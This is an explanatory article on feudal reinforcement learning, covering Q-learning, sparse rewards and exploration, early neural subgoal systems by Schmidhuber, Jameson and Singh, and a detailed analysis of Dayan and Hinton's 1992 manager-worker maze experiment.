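# Feudal reinforcement learning: from Dayan and Hinton's managers to deep hierarchical agents

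## Reinforcement learning and the difficulty of rare rewards

Feudal reinforcement learning trains a program in layers. A manager chooses subgoals, and a worker below it takes the actions and earns reward for reaching the subgoals it is given. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method as a way to speed up learning and tested it on a simple maze, where it explored more efficiently than a standard method without layers. Researchers have since rebuilt it with neural networks, often for tasks where rewards are rare. Whether the layers help with such tasks, and which part of the design is responsible, is harder to establish than it looks.

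### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent picks an action *a* in its current state *s*, then receives a numerical reward *r* and moves to a new state *s′*. In a maze, the state might be the square the agent stands on, the actions might be the four compass moves, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. One run from start to finish is called an episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

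Most of the theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A problem with this property is called a Markov decision process.

The agent should care about the whole stream of future rewards, not only the next one. The usual way to add them up is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route. With γ = 0 it would ignore everything beyond the next step, and with γ = 1 it would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

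The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return if it starts in state *s* and follows its policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Q-values are convenient because the agent can choose what to do in each state by picking the action with the highest Q-value.

### The Q-learning update

At the start the agent has no idea what the Q-values are, and it has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, the algorithm on which Dayan and Hinton built, does this with a table that has one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step the agent adjusts a single entry:

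Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The first two terms in the bracket give a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The full bracket is the difference between that estimate and the old entry, and the step size η sets what fraction of the difference the agent adds to the old entry.

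Murphy works this through on a strip of three squares with an exit at each end. Only the bottom exit pays a reward, of 1. Take γ = 0.9, η = 1 and a table full of zeros. In the first episode the agent wanders about and finally steps from the third square into the paying exit, so the entry for "down" in the third square becomes 1. Every other entry is still 0, including those for the moves that brought the agent there. In the second episode the agent steps down from the second square to the third. The reward for that move is 0, but the best entry in the third square is now 1, so the update is

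0 + 1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 ] = 0.9

With η = 0.5, the same step would have given 0.45. In the third episode, the update reaches the first square, and its entry for "down" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Q-learning's table is guaranteed to converge to the Q-values of the best possible policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. A common way to keep trying every action is to take a random one with some small probability ε, and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value. But the guarantee puts no useful limit on how long convergence takes, which is the main difficulty when reward is rare.

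### From tables to neural networks

A table is impractical when the states are camera images, because the agent will hardly ever see the same image twice. Neural function approximation replaces the table with a network that estimates values or action probabilities, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. With a network, however, Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge and can become unstable.

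Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy from experience that an earlier or different policy produced. This makes experience replay possible, in which the agent stores past steps in memory and trains on random samples of them, using each step many times.

Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. The learning signal is very noisy, and a common remedy is to weight each action by its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

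Goal-conditioned policies and intrinsic reward also matter for managers and workers. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input, so a single network can pursue many goals. Intrinsic reward is reward the agent generates for itself, for instance for visiting unfamiliar states or, in a feudal agent, for making progress towards a subgoal.

### Finding the reward and learning from it

Reward is sparse when it is zero on almost every step. An agent that has never received a reward has a table full of zeros and no grounds for preferring any action, so it moves at random until it happens to reach one. Finding a reward at all is the exploration problem. The agent must then work out which of its many earlier actions led to the reward. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961.

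In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use a standard test task to distinguish exploration from credit assignment. The agent has to pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Exploration has to produce the first success, which happens by chance. Credit assignment then has to work out, from a record of that episode perhaps hundreds of moves long, that picking up the key mattered and most of the wandering did not. Most methods work backwards from the end and favour actions that came shortly before the reward, so they tend to undervalue picking up the key.

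In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a failing agent looks much the same either way. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest that if the agent's experience already contains enough successes and it still doesn't learn, the problem is credit assignment. Nobody knows in general how many successes are enough, but there is evidence that a few isolated ones are often too few. Several standard algorithms struggle to learn from them, and training more often on the successful episodes helps a great deal.

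They also distinguish sparse reward from delayed reward. If an agent receives plenty of reward, but only long after the actions that earned it, it faces a credit assignment problem but not much of an exploration problem. A single reward at the far end of a maze is both sparse and delayed.

The difficulty of exploration depends heavily on what happens after a mistake. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of states in which one action moves the agent a step forward and the other ends the episode. The only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent that picks actions at random needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If the reward takes twenty correct choices in a row, the chance of reaching it in a given episode is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The growth is much slower when a mistake only sends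 the agent backwards.

### A random walk down a corridor

Suppose an agent starts at a wall at one end of a corridor, with a reward *n* cells away. At each step it moves one cell forward or back with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only move forward. It takes *n*² steps on average to reach the reward.

Lovász (1993), in *Random Walks on Graphs*, proves that an agent moving at random from a wall takes an average of exactly n² steps to reach a cell *n* cells away. It reaches the first cell in 1 step. Reaching the second takes 3 more on average, because half the time the agent goes back to the wall and has to start again. The next cell takes 5 more, then 7, and the *k*-th takes 2k − 1. These are the first *n* odd numbers, which sum to n². A reward 100 cells away therefore takes an average of 10,000 steps to reach, though the direct route takes 100.

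Now suppose a worker can reliably move ten cells forward or back on command, and a manager chooses the direction at random. The manager does the same random walk, but on a corridor only ten commands long, so it needs 10² = 100 commands on average. Each command takes ten steps, so the agent finds the reward after about 1,000 steps.

The corridor has become a hundred times easier to explore if we count decisions, and ten times easier if we count steps. Machado et al. (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, measure exploration by the average number of decisions that a random walk needs to get from one state to another. However, the number of steps usually determines how long a run takes in a simulator or on a robot.

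Credit assignment also gets easier. With the one-step update above, an agent that walks straight to the reward propagates the reward's value back one cell per episode, so the value takes about a hundred such episodes to reach the wall. A manager that learns values for its commands propagates it back ten cells per episode and needs only about ten episodes.

All of this assumes that the worker is already competent, but training it takes additional experience. If an untrained worker ignores its commands and steps at random, the search still takes 10,000 steps. The subgoals do give it earlier feedback. Starting from the wall, it reaches the tenth cell after about 100 steps and can receive its first intrinsic reward there. Whether learning from that feedback is worthwhile depends on how much the worker has to learn and how often it can reuse the result. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov,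 Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pitfall in which discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, which has a single policy and chooses a primitive action at every step.

The length of each command also matters. By the same arithmetic, a worker that could move fifty cells at a time would cut the search to 4 commands and 200 steps, but longer moves make it harder to stop in the right place. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) analyses a similar case, a square grid *d* cells wide in which the agent can repeat a compass move up to *m* times. For large grids, the best *m* is about the square root of *d*, or about ten when *d* is 100. The gain comes from how longer moves change exploration, not from having fewer things to learn.

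Longer moves can also hurt exploration. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested an agent that chose at random among single steps and options, which are ready-made routines lasting many steps. The first few options made exploration worse, and the agent did much better than with single steps alone only once it had enough of them. A long routine can undo dozens of single steps, and having only a few routines keeps returning the agent to the same places.

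In the straight corridor, "move ten cells" is the same as taking one action ten times, which a flat agent can do without a manager or subgoals. Murphy describes a method in which the agent sometimes picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps. Flat agents can also speed up credit assignment by updating from the rewards of several steps at once, which carries a rare reward back through many states. A trained worker should have the advantage in a winding maze, where repeating one action soon runs the agent into a wall. But when a hierarchical agent beats a flat one, it isn't obvious whether the improvement comes from the subgoals or simply from not changing direction at every step.

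### A manager and a worker

In the simplest feudal agent, the manager chooses a subgoal based on the state, such as a place to reach. The worker sees the subgoal and takes primitive actions, typically for a fixed number of steps or until it reaches the subgoal, and then the manager chooses again. The manager learns from the environment reward, while the worker learns from an intrinsic reward for achieving the subgoal, whether or not the subgoal was a good one. The worker can therefore improve long before the agent has found the reward that defines the task. Dayan and Hinton's design allowed more than two levels, with each manager setting tasks for the sub-managers below it.

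None of this lets the agent do anything that a flat agent couldn't. Any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state, provided the agent observes the state in full. Primitive actions are therefore always enough to express the best policy, as Klissarov and colleagues point out. In such a problem, a hierarchy can make learning easier but cannot raise the best achievable return, and it can lower that return if it removes choices. If a manager can only ask for moves of exactly ten cells, the agent will never stop at cell 95, even if the reward is there. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) avoids this problem by adding long moves while keeping the single steps, so the agent can still follow the optimal policy.

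## Neural networks that learned subgoals, 1987 to 1992

Dayan and Hinton's maze agent stored its Q-values in tables. By the time they described it, researchers in Munich, Texas and Massachusetts had already built layered agents from neural networks. One group trained a network to propose points on the way to a goal, another trained a slow network to steer a fast one, and a third trained a network to switch between several Q-learners.

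Dayan and Hinton credit the idea of a manager that sets tasks to Hinton's 1987 technical report on learning in neural networks and to Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis, which introduced Q-learning.

### Learning subgoals through a model

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning to Generate Subgoals for Action Sequences*, started from a complaint about credit assignment. Existing methods passed credit back one time step at a time, even when the agent already knew long routines that would do most of a new task. Schmidhuber wanted the agent to combine those routines and ignore what happened inside them. His system had three networks:

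- The executer is the worker. It takes in a start, a goal and the current observation, and puts out a movement.
- The evaluator takes in a start and a goal and predicts whether the executer can get from one to the other. An output of 0 means that it can, 1 means that it can't, and values in between mean that it gets close.
- The subgoal generator is the manager. It takes in a start and a goal and puts out one or more intermediate points.

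With a single subgoal *m* between start *s* and goal *g*, both legs of the journey should be within the executer's ability. If e is the evaluator's output, the generator should therefore minimise

L = ½ e(s, m)² + ½ e(m, g)²

In each iteration the generator proposes a point, and two identical copies of the evaluator score the two legs. Because the evaluator is a neural network, backpropagation can work out how each score would change if the point moved slightly. The chain rule then carries this information into the generator's weights *w*:

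∂L/∂w = [ e(s, m) ∂e(s, m)/∂m + e(m, g) ∂e(m, g)/∂m ] ∂m/∂w

Training moves the generator's weights a small step in the direction that lowers L. The evaluator's weights stay fixed, because otherwise training could lower L simply by making the predictions too optimistic.

Suppose the generator proposes a point too close to an obstacle, and the evaluator scores the two legs 0.6 and 0.4. Then L is ½ (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.26. If both scores fall as the point moves away from the obstacle, the update moves the point in that direction. When the scores reach 0.4 and 0.2, L is 0.10.

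The agent doesn't move during this process, because the slope of the evaluator's output gives the direction of improvement. A manager that learned by trial and error would have to send the worker to each candidate point. However, the method depends on the evaluator. Where its output is flat, there is no direction to follow, and the search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

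Schmidhuber tested the system in a square world with a square obstacle in the middle. The executer first learned to move a simulated animal in a straight line towards any goal, with the correct direction supplied at every step. The evaluator then learned from the results of sending the animal between random points. Finally, the generator received pairs of points that the executer couldn't connect by itself. Within about ten iterations, the generator found subgoals that led the animal around the obstacle.

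Ten iterations is very few, but they came after 100,000 practice runs for the executer and a million training examples for the evaluator. The executer had a teacher, and the evaluator's training signal depended on how far from the goal the animal stopped, so the agent did not have to find a rare reward.

For longer routes, Schmidhuber proposed a recurrent generator that produces one subgoal, uses it as the new starting point, and produces the next. The system could choose the number of subgoals by trying none, then one, then two, and so on.

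Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler (1992), in *Planning Simple Trajectories Using Neural Subgoal Generators*, replaced the obstacle with circular swamps that cost more to cross near the middle. This time they calculated the costs and their gradients from the geometry instead of training an evaluator. A recurrent generator took 20 iterations to place two subgoals around a single swamp. A generator that produced all its subgoals at once took 22 iterations to place five among many swamps. Each subgoal ends one leg of the path and begins the next. The cost gradients of the two legs may push it in different directions, and it settles where they balance.

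In the follow-up, Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler reported that after training on a range of random tasks, the generator often gave poor subgoals for new ones. They also argued that conventional reinforcement learning would take "nearly forever" on such tasks if each step was tiny compared with the obstacles. This is plausible, but they did not run the comparison.

In a recent re-implementation, cybertronai's *subgoal-obstacle-avoidance*, the agent reached the goal in 98.5% of arenas with two learned subgoals and in none without them. Failure without subgoals was guaranteed, because the worker always walks straight at its target and an obstacle always blocks the straight line to the goal. The start and goal also never changed, and the subgoal generator mostly used a single detour, up the left edge and along the top, which worked for nearly every layout.

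### A slow network steering a fast one

Jameson (1990), in *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, worked on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright and the cart on the track. It has to act often because the pole falls quickly, but the cart drifts slowly, so the effect of a push on the cart's position only becomes clear many steps later.

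A single-level controller that acted 50 times a second learned the task in only 6 of 30 runs. When it acted 25 or 17 times a second, it succeeded in about half (15 and 14 runs). Slower control makes the pole harder to balance, but Jameson thought it improved learning because it put fewer steps between a push and its consequences.

In the two-level controller, the manager chose a target angle Y for the pole once every 40 steps. The worker acted at every step and received a penalty of (Y − θ)², where θ is the pole's actual angle. The manager steered the cart by choosing these targets, because holding the pole at a steady lean requires the cart to accelerate at g tan θ, or about 0.86 metres per second squared for a lean of 5 degrees. The manager's penalty came from the environment and grew as the pole tilted or the cart moved away from the centre. Jameson noted parallels with Watkins's thesis,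 which used ship navigation to illustrate hierarchical control.

Jameson trained the levels one after the other. The worker first learned to follow random commands, and Jameson then froze its weights. Next, a model network learned to predict where the cart and pole would be 40 steps after a command. Finally, the manager learned which commands kept the cart centred. Jameson thought training both levels at once would be much harder, because each level learns best when its surroundings, including the other level, stay the same.

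The two-level controller succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, but whether it learned faster is less clear. Jameson puts the training at about 300,000 steps with two levels and 360,000 with one, but his table lists only 110,000 steps for the single-level runs that succeeded. The hierarchy also benefited from its designer's knowledge that the pole's angle was useful to command. The reward was delayed but not sparse, since the manager's penalty changed at every step.

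Jameson's other version gave both levels the same environment reward. The worker then had no separate incentive to follow the manager's commands and, given enough time, learned to ignore them as "disturbances to be rejected". To prevent this, Jameson added a term to the worker's training that made its predicted future reward depend on the command. The worker then had to respond to commands, but could learn its own way of responding.

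This version solved the task in 5 of 15 runs. In the failures, the worker's responses often didn't take the cart and pole through enough different situations for the manager to learn from. Dayan and Hinton later wrote that both of Jameson's systems learned "very effectively", which somewhat overstates this version's results. The two versions are early evidence that it matters how the worker is rewarded, since the hierarchy was reliable when the worker had a separate reward for obedience but needed an extra mechanism to work at all when the reward was shared.

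### Choosing who acts

In Singh's (1992) *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, the upper level chose which of several workers would act, rather than telling one worker what to do.

The agent had to learn six tasks on a small grid. Three required it to visit a single location, A, B or C. The other three combined these visits in sequence: A then C, B then C, and A then B then C. Each step carried a small penalty, and the agent received a reward only when it finished the whole task. It received a label for each task, but the label did not identify the task's parts. It could tell which locations it had already visited.

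Singh's agent had three Q-learners and a gating module that chose one of them at each step. After a step, the agent compared every Q-learner's prediction with the new estimate of the Q-value. The Q-learner with the smallest error received the largest update, and the gating module became more likely to choose it in the same circumstances. Each Q-learner therefore came to specialise in one simple task. The gating module learned from the accuracy of the Q-learners' predictions rather than directly from reward.

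A Q-learner can be reused because of how the combined tasks are built. Suppose the agent is on its way to A as the first part of "A then C". Whatever route it takes to A, the rest of the task starts from the same place and has the same best return. If there is no discounting and steps cost the same in every task, then

Q(s, a) in the combined task = Q(s, a) in the simple task + K

where K depends on the combined task and the current part of it, but not on the state or action. Adding a constant doesn't change which action is best, so the agent can use what it knows about visiting A and only has to learn K.

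At first this agent did worse than one with a separate Q-learner for each of the six tasks, because the gating module had to learn which Q-learner to use. Once it had, the agent learned all six tasks quickly. In another experiment, Singh trained one Q-learner to visit C, froze it, added a second and gave the agent only the task "B then C". The second Q-learner learned to visit B without practising that task alone. When Singh left the first one unfrozen, it partly forgot how to visit C, and learning took longer.

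The grid agent used tables. In *The Efficient Learning of Multiple Task Sequences*, Singh also simulated a robot that used neural networks and sensed its surroundings through 16 distance and brightness readings. The gated agent learned the task "A then B then C", but the agent with separate networks did not. It completed the sequence at most a couple of times, because random movement so rarely visits three places in the right order.

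This is the closest of these early experiments to a test of sparse reward, and the layered agent clearly beat the competing agent. But it did so by practising the simple tasks, each with its own reward, and reusing what it learned. The competing agent also practised them, but kept what it learned in separate networks. Singh did not test a single flat network trained on all six tasks, which might also have reused some learning across tasks.

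A manager can exert control by choosing a worker or by setting a task, and Dayan and Hinton point out that one manager could do both. A gating module can select only as many behaviours as there are workers, but no worker has to learn what a command means. A manager that sets tasks can produce many behaviours with a single worker, as Jameson's did by varying the angle, but the worker must learn to respond to each command. Dayan and Hinton studied task-setting and described Singh's work as the converse case.

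### Who was first

Schmidhuber says that he introduced hierarchical reinforcement learning with differentiable subgoal generators in 1990, and the record supports his claim about the generators. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes a version with one subgoal and mentions successful robot experiments, but gives no figures. Hinton was an editor of the volume it appeared in. Dayan and Hinton thank Schmidhuber for discussions but cite none of his papers, although they describe Jameson's and Singh's work.

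A broader claim to have invented hierarchical reinforcement learning would be harder to defend, because Hinton and Watkins had made earlier proposals. Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler list work by Watkins, Jameson and Singh among the few previous attempts to build new behaviour out of familiar action sequences, and call their approach entirely different. Jameson's place in the chronology is uncertain because his manuscript is dated March 1990 but cites papers from later that year.

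Schmidhuber has continued to press the distinction, writing in *On Learning to Think* (2015) that feudal reinforcement learning does not directly address the automatic discovery of subgoals. That is fair to the extent that Dayan and Hinton's managers chose from a fixed set of commands, while his generator could place a subgoal anywhere. He also suggested corrections about early subgoal research to The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, and its author added them.

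The main technical difference is how the manager learns. Schmidhuber's generator follows gradients through a model of what the worker can do. Dayan and Hinton's managers try commands and learn from the results, which takes more experience but requires no differentiable model. Jameson's manager falls between the two, because it learns from environment reward, but in the main version the gradients reach it through the network that predicts the effect of a command 40 steps later.

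The two approaches also solve different problems. Schmidhuber's generator receives the goal as an input and has to find a path to it, so it never needs to find a reward by chance. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the agent doesn't know where the goal is, and its managers have to help it search.

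## Feudal reinforcement learning, 1992

Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy of managers modelled on a feudal fiefdom. Each manager sets tasks for the managers directly below it and rewards or punishes them. It has absolute power over them but has to satisfy its own manager. Only the lowest managers act in the environment.

Each manager only sets tasks and never chooses between sub-managers, so one manager is active at each level. Ahilan and Dayan (2019) note in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have largely studied feudal learning in this form, with one worker per manager acting at a time.

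Dayan and Hinton expected a suitable hierarchy to divide a large task into smaller ones, let high-level managers make decisions that last for many steps, and make exploration more selective. A manager that predicts reward in a distant region can send the agent there without having it explore everything on the way.

### The maze and its managers

The agent has to find a goal in a square maze with a U-shaped barrier, and it doesn't know where the goal is. Dayan and Hinton illustrate a version that is 8 squares wide. They divide the maze into quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and each block into four squares. One manager is responsible for the whole maze, one for each of the 4 quarters and one for each of the 16 blocks, which makes 21 managers.

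A manager can give five commands. North, South, East and West tell the level below to move the agent into the neighbouring region in that direction. The fifth, written \*, tells it to search for the goal inside the current region. A flat agent doesn't need this command, but without it a manager could only keep sending the agent from one region to the next.

The commands available depend on the scale:

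- For the whole maze, the only command is \*, because there is nowhere else to go.
- For quarters and blocks, all five commands are available.
- For single squares, only the four compass moves are available, because there is nothing to search inside a square.

The top manager therefore has a permanent order to search the maze. It does this by giving one of the five commands to the manager of the agent's current quarter, which then gives a command to the manager of the current block. The block managers are the workers, and they choose the primitive moves.

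The commands start as arbitrary labels, with nothing built into a block manager to link "South" to going south. The manager learns which moves earn a reward when that label is present, and the label comes to mean whatever behaviour it produces.

### Reward hiding

Under Dayan and Hinton's first principle, a manager must reward its sub-manager for obeying, whether or not its obedience helps with the manager's own task. Murphy expresses this principle by saying that only the top manager sees the environment reward.

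Suppose the goal is in the south of the maze and the top manager mistakenly orders the agent north. A quarter manager that gets the agent there still earns its reward, even though the agent is now further from the goal. The top manager made the mistake, so it has to learn to give better orders.

A manager that disobeys the one directly above it gets no reward, even if the result satisfies a command from higher up. Suppose the top manager orders a move south into the next quarter. The quarter manager plans a detour and tells the block manager to move the agent sideways, but the block manager moves it south instead and happens to cross into the right quarter. This carries out the top manager's order, but the block manager gets no reward because it disobeyed the quarter manager.

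This lets the lower levels learn long before the agent has solved the maze, though it seems wasteful. The maze has only one goal, while a block manager can earn a reward by moving the agent a square or two. Away from walls, an agent that moves at random leaves a block of four squares after two steps on average, because half of the possible moves lead out of it. If it is equally likely to start on any of the four squares, it leaves by the ordered side a quarter of the time. An untrained block manager ordered to move in some direction will therefore obey by chance about once every eight steps, wherever the goal is.

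Reward hiding also gives the worker no reason to ignore its manager. In Jameson's pole-balancing system, the worker did ignore its manager when both levels shared the environment reward. But with reward hiding, a worker can't correct a bad order, even when the environment reward would have shown that the order was bad. FeUdal Networks, a neural version from 2017, relaxed the rule by also giving the worker some of the environment reward.

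In the maze, the goal does influence the lower levels through the \* command. A manager told to search its region obeys by finding the goal, so obeying the command also completes the task.

### Information hiding

The second principle is that a manager observes the environment's state only in as much detail as its own choices require. The top manager chooses moves from quarter to quarter, so it needs information about which quarter the agent is in, but not which square.

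Information is also hidden between the levels. A block manager receives the quarter manager's order, but not the order the top manager gave the quarter manager. The top manager receives no record of which blocks the agent passed through to carry out its order. It needs information only on whether the order succeeded and what penalty the agent incurred.

Hiding the higher commands keeps the tables small. A block manager's choice depends on the agent's square and on one of five commands. With 64 squares and four moves, the block managers need 64 × 5 × 4 = 1,280 entries in total. If their choices also depended on the top manager's command, they would need five times as many, or 6,400. Each additional level of commands would multiply the number by five again.

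A block manager that doesn't know the higher-level task can sometimes miss a shortcut. Suppose the top manager wants the agent to leave the quarter by its southern edge, and the quarter manager has told the block manager to go sideways first. If the block manager knew the reason, it might go south at once. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge this inefficiency, but point out that giving every manager all the information would leave each one with a problem as large as the original.

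### From a command to a step

Dayan and Hinton give an example in which the agent is on square (6,6) of the 8 × 8 maze. The second coordinate increases towards the north. The square belongs to block (3,3), which belongs to quarter (2,2).

1. The top manager looks up the agent's quarter and orders it to go South, into quarter (2,1).
2. The manager of quarter (2,2) looks up the agent's block and the order "South". Two blocks lie just across the southern edge, (3,2) and (4,2), and reaching either one would satisfy the order. The manager's Q-values estimate the length of the path to them for each choice. Suppose it also chooses South.
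3. The manager of block (3,3) looks up the agent's square and its own order, which is again "South". Suppose it chooses the primitive move South.
4. The agent moves to square (6,5).

The agent is still in the same block and quarter, so the orders from the two higher levels remain in force. A manager gets control back only when the agent enters a new region at that manager's scale. If the block manager chooses South again, the agent moves to square (6,4), which is in a new block and a new quarter. All three managers have then succeeded, and the top manager can give a new order.

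The hierarchy has temporal abstraction because the top manager's decision lasts until the agent leaves the quarter, rather than for a fixed number of steps.

The managers choose with the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. Because the Q-values here are path lengths, lower is better, and a common form of the rule is

P(a) ∝ exp(−Q(a) / T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. With T = 1, an action with an estimated path length of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a path length of 2. At a high temperature the choice is almost uniform, while at a low one the agent nearly always chooses the action with the shortest estimated path.

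### Learning from the step

After each primitive move, the system may update the Q-values at every level where the agent has changed region. In the example, the first move south changes only the agent's square, so it affects only the block manager's values. The second also changes the agent's block and quarter, so it can affect the values at all three levels.

Dayan and Hinton describe the update in words. If each move at a given level counts as one step, we can write it as

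Q(x, u, a) ← Q(x, u, a) + η [ 1 + min Q(x′, u, a′) − Q(x, u, a) ]

Here *x* is the agent's location at that level, *u* is the order from above, *a* is the chosen action and *x′* is the new location. This is the Q-learning update without discounting. Each move adds 1 to the path length, and a minimum replaces the maximum because shorter paths are better. When a move completes the order, the remaining path length is zero, so the update omits the minimum.

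When the manager of quarter (2,2) is ordered to go South, its entry for South in block (3,3) should settle at 1 if no barrier is in the way. The entry for South in block (3,4), one block further north, should settle at 2. The entry for moving sideways from block (3,3) should also be 2, since the agent still has to go south afterwards.

A level updates its values only if the levels below did what they were told. In Dayan and Hinton's words, managers should learn only from the "honest labour" of their sub-managers. In the earlier example, the block manager ignored its order to go sideways and reached the right quarter by accident. The managers above learned nothing from that move because it was not reliable evidence about their own commands.

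The rule also protects good commands when workers fail to carry them out. In *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies*, Carvalho, Melo and Santos describe a common problem early in training, when a manager sets a sensible goal but doesn't get the credit it deserves because the worker fails to reach it. In Dayan and Hinton's system, such a failure doesn't change the manager's estimate.

However, if managers never learned from failure, they could go on giving impossible orders forever. A block manager told to search for the goal in a block that doesn't contain it will never succeed. The version of the paper on the University of Toronto's website includes a sentence, missing from the proceedings version, in which Dayan and Hinton say that such cases require a time-out. They don't say how long the time-out should be or how it should change the Q-values.

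### How much there is to learn

It would be natural to assume that the hierarchy gives the agent less to learn, but in this maze it has considerably more. A flat Q-learner for the 8 × 8 maze needs one entry for each of four moves on each of 64 squares, or 256 in total. The feudal system needs an entry for every combination of location, order and choice:

| Choice of move between | Locations | Possible orders | Choices | Entries |
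|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quarters | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Blocks | 16 | 5 | 5 | 400 |
| Squares | 64 | 5 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Total | | | | 1,700 |

This is more than six times the size of the flat table. The count follows from Dayan and Hinton's description of what each manager's Q-values depend on, although they don't give a total. It includes orders that can never succeed, such as going north from the northern edge of the maze.

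Most of the increase comes from the lowest level, which has to learn to obey five orders on every square, while the flat agent learns only one route to the goal from each square. The ratio hardly changes in larger mazes. If the same division continues down to single squares, a 32 × 32 maze takes 28,900 entries, about seven times the flat agent's 4,096.

The higher levels, by contrast, are small. Once the lower levels are competent, the top manager has only 20 values to learn, however large the maze is. The hierarchy could help by reducing the search for the goal to a few choices between large regions, and by letting the agent practise much of the rest of the task before it finds the goal.

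### The experiment

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with standard one-step Q-learning on a 32 × 32 version of the maze. After various numbers of learning iterations, they measured how many steps each system took to reach the goal, averaged over all possible test locations.

The feudal system was slower at first. It wasted many primitive moves while its workers learned to carry out orders from above, and its managers also had to learn not to ask for impossible moves or search in the wrong places.

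After a while, the feudal system began to learn much faster than the flat one. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to the more selective exploration they had expected from the hierarchy. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system seemed to overtake the flat one in fewer iterations as the task became more complex, but Dayan and Hinton don't report the figures.

Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal and let both systems continue learning. The pattern was similar. The feudal system was slow to stop searching in the old location, but after that it explored efficiently, because its lower levels could still navigate the maze.

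The second task shows the purpose of the extra table entries most clearly. A flat Q-learner's values all measure distance to one goal, so most of them are wrong when the goal moves. The feudal system's lower levels also store how to move between regions that weren't on the route to the old goal. Most of this information remains correct, and only the values for finding the goal have to change. Dayan and Hinton therefore suggest that the method is more likely to be useful where tasks change.

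Learning began entirely from the bottom up because, under the update rule, a manager can't learn from its orders until the level below has started to obey them. Later the highest levels learned good actions too, and learning also began to proceed from the top down. Dayan and Hinton say this generally helped, because the coarse levels have far fewer states and it is easier to work out what to do there.

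The results are encouraging but not conclusive. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the results with care. They don't mention repeated runs, so the curves may partly reflect chance. They also don't define a learning iteration. If it means one journey to the goal, two systems could take very different numbers of steps in the same number of iterations.

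The comparison also does not show which part of the hierarchy was responsible for the difference. Unlike the flat system, the feudal system had large moves, separate rewards for obedience, coarse tables at the higher levels and a division of the maze supplied by its designers. Dayan and Hinton's explanation in terms of exploration is plausible, and the results after the goal was moved support the idea that reusable low-level skills matter. However, they did not remove the components one at a time, or test a flat agent that repeated its actions or updated from several steps at once.

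The maze isn't a pure case of sparse reward either. If the Q-values measure path length, every step carries a penalty. The penalty is the same everywhere, so it doesn't show the agent where the goal is, but it can discourage the agent from returning to squares it has already tried. How much this helped either system depends on the starting values in the tables, which Dayan and Hinton don't report.

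### What the hierarchy costs

The most basic weakness Dayan and Hinton acknowledge is that the method needs a sensible division of the state space. Splitting the maze into quarters was fairly arbitrary, but each quarter was a connected area. If a high-level region consisted of squares scattered around the maze, an order to move to the next region would have no consistent meaning and the system would perform badly.

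The set of commands is also fixed in advance. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) that the designer has to supply both the commands and the reward for obeying each one, and the system learns only how to use and carry them out. Dayan and Hinton suggest loosening this requirement by having managers record the changes of state they have experienced and use the resulting states as goals for their sub-managers. This would only require managers to consistently reward the right transitions, but Dayan and Hinton did not test it.

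Sub-managers also waste effort learning to obey orders that do not help reach the goal. If the task never changes, a flat agent may well learn the route before the feudal agent has finished learning to obey.

Even when the system finds the goal, it may take a poor route. In Dayan and Hinton's example with the goal on square (3,3), the actions it had learned were generally correct except on the right-hand side of the barrier. On square (8,5), for instance, it tended to go north when south would have been better.

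Dayan and Hinton attribute such errors to the way they divided the maze. Square (8,5) is on the southern edge of its quarter, so one step south would take the agent into the next quarter. But the top manager's input identifies only the quarter, so it has to use the same preferences for all 16 squares and can't command the agent to go south from the edge but another way from the middle. This likely explains the error, although Dayan and Hinton don't trace it in detail.

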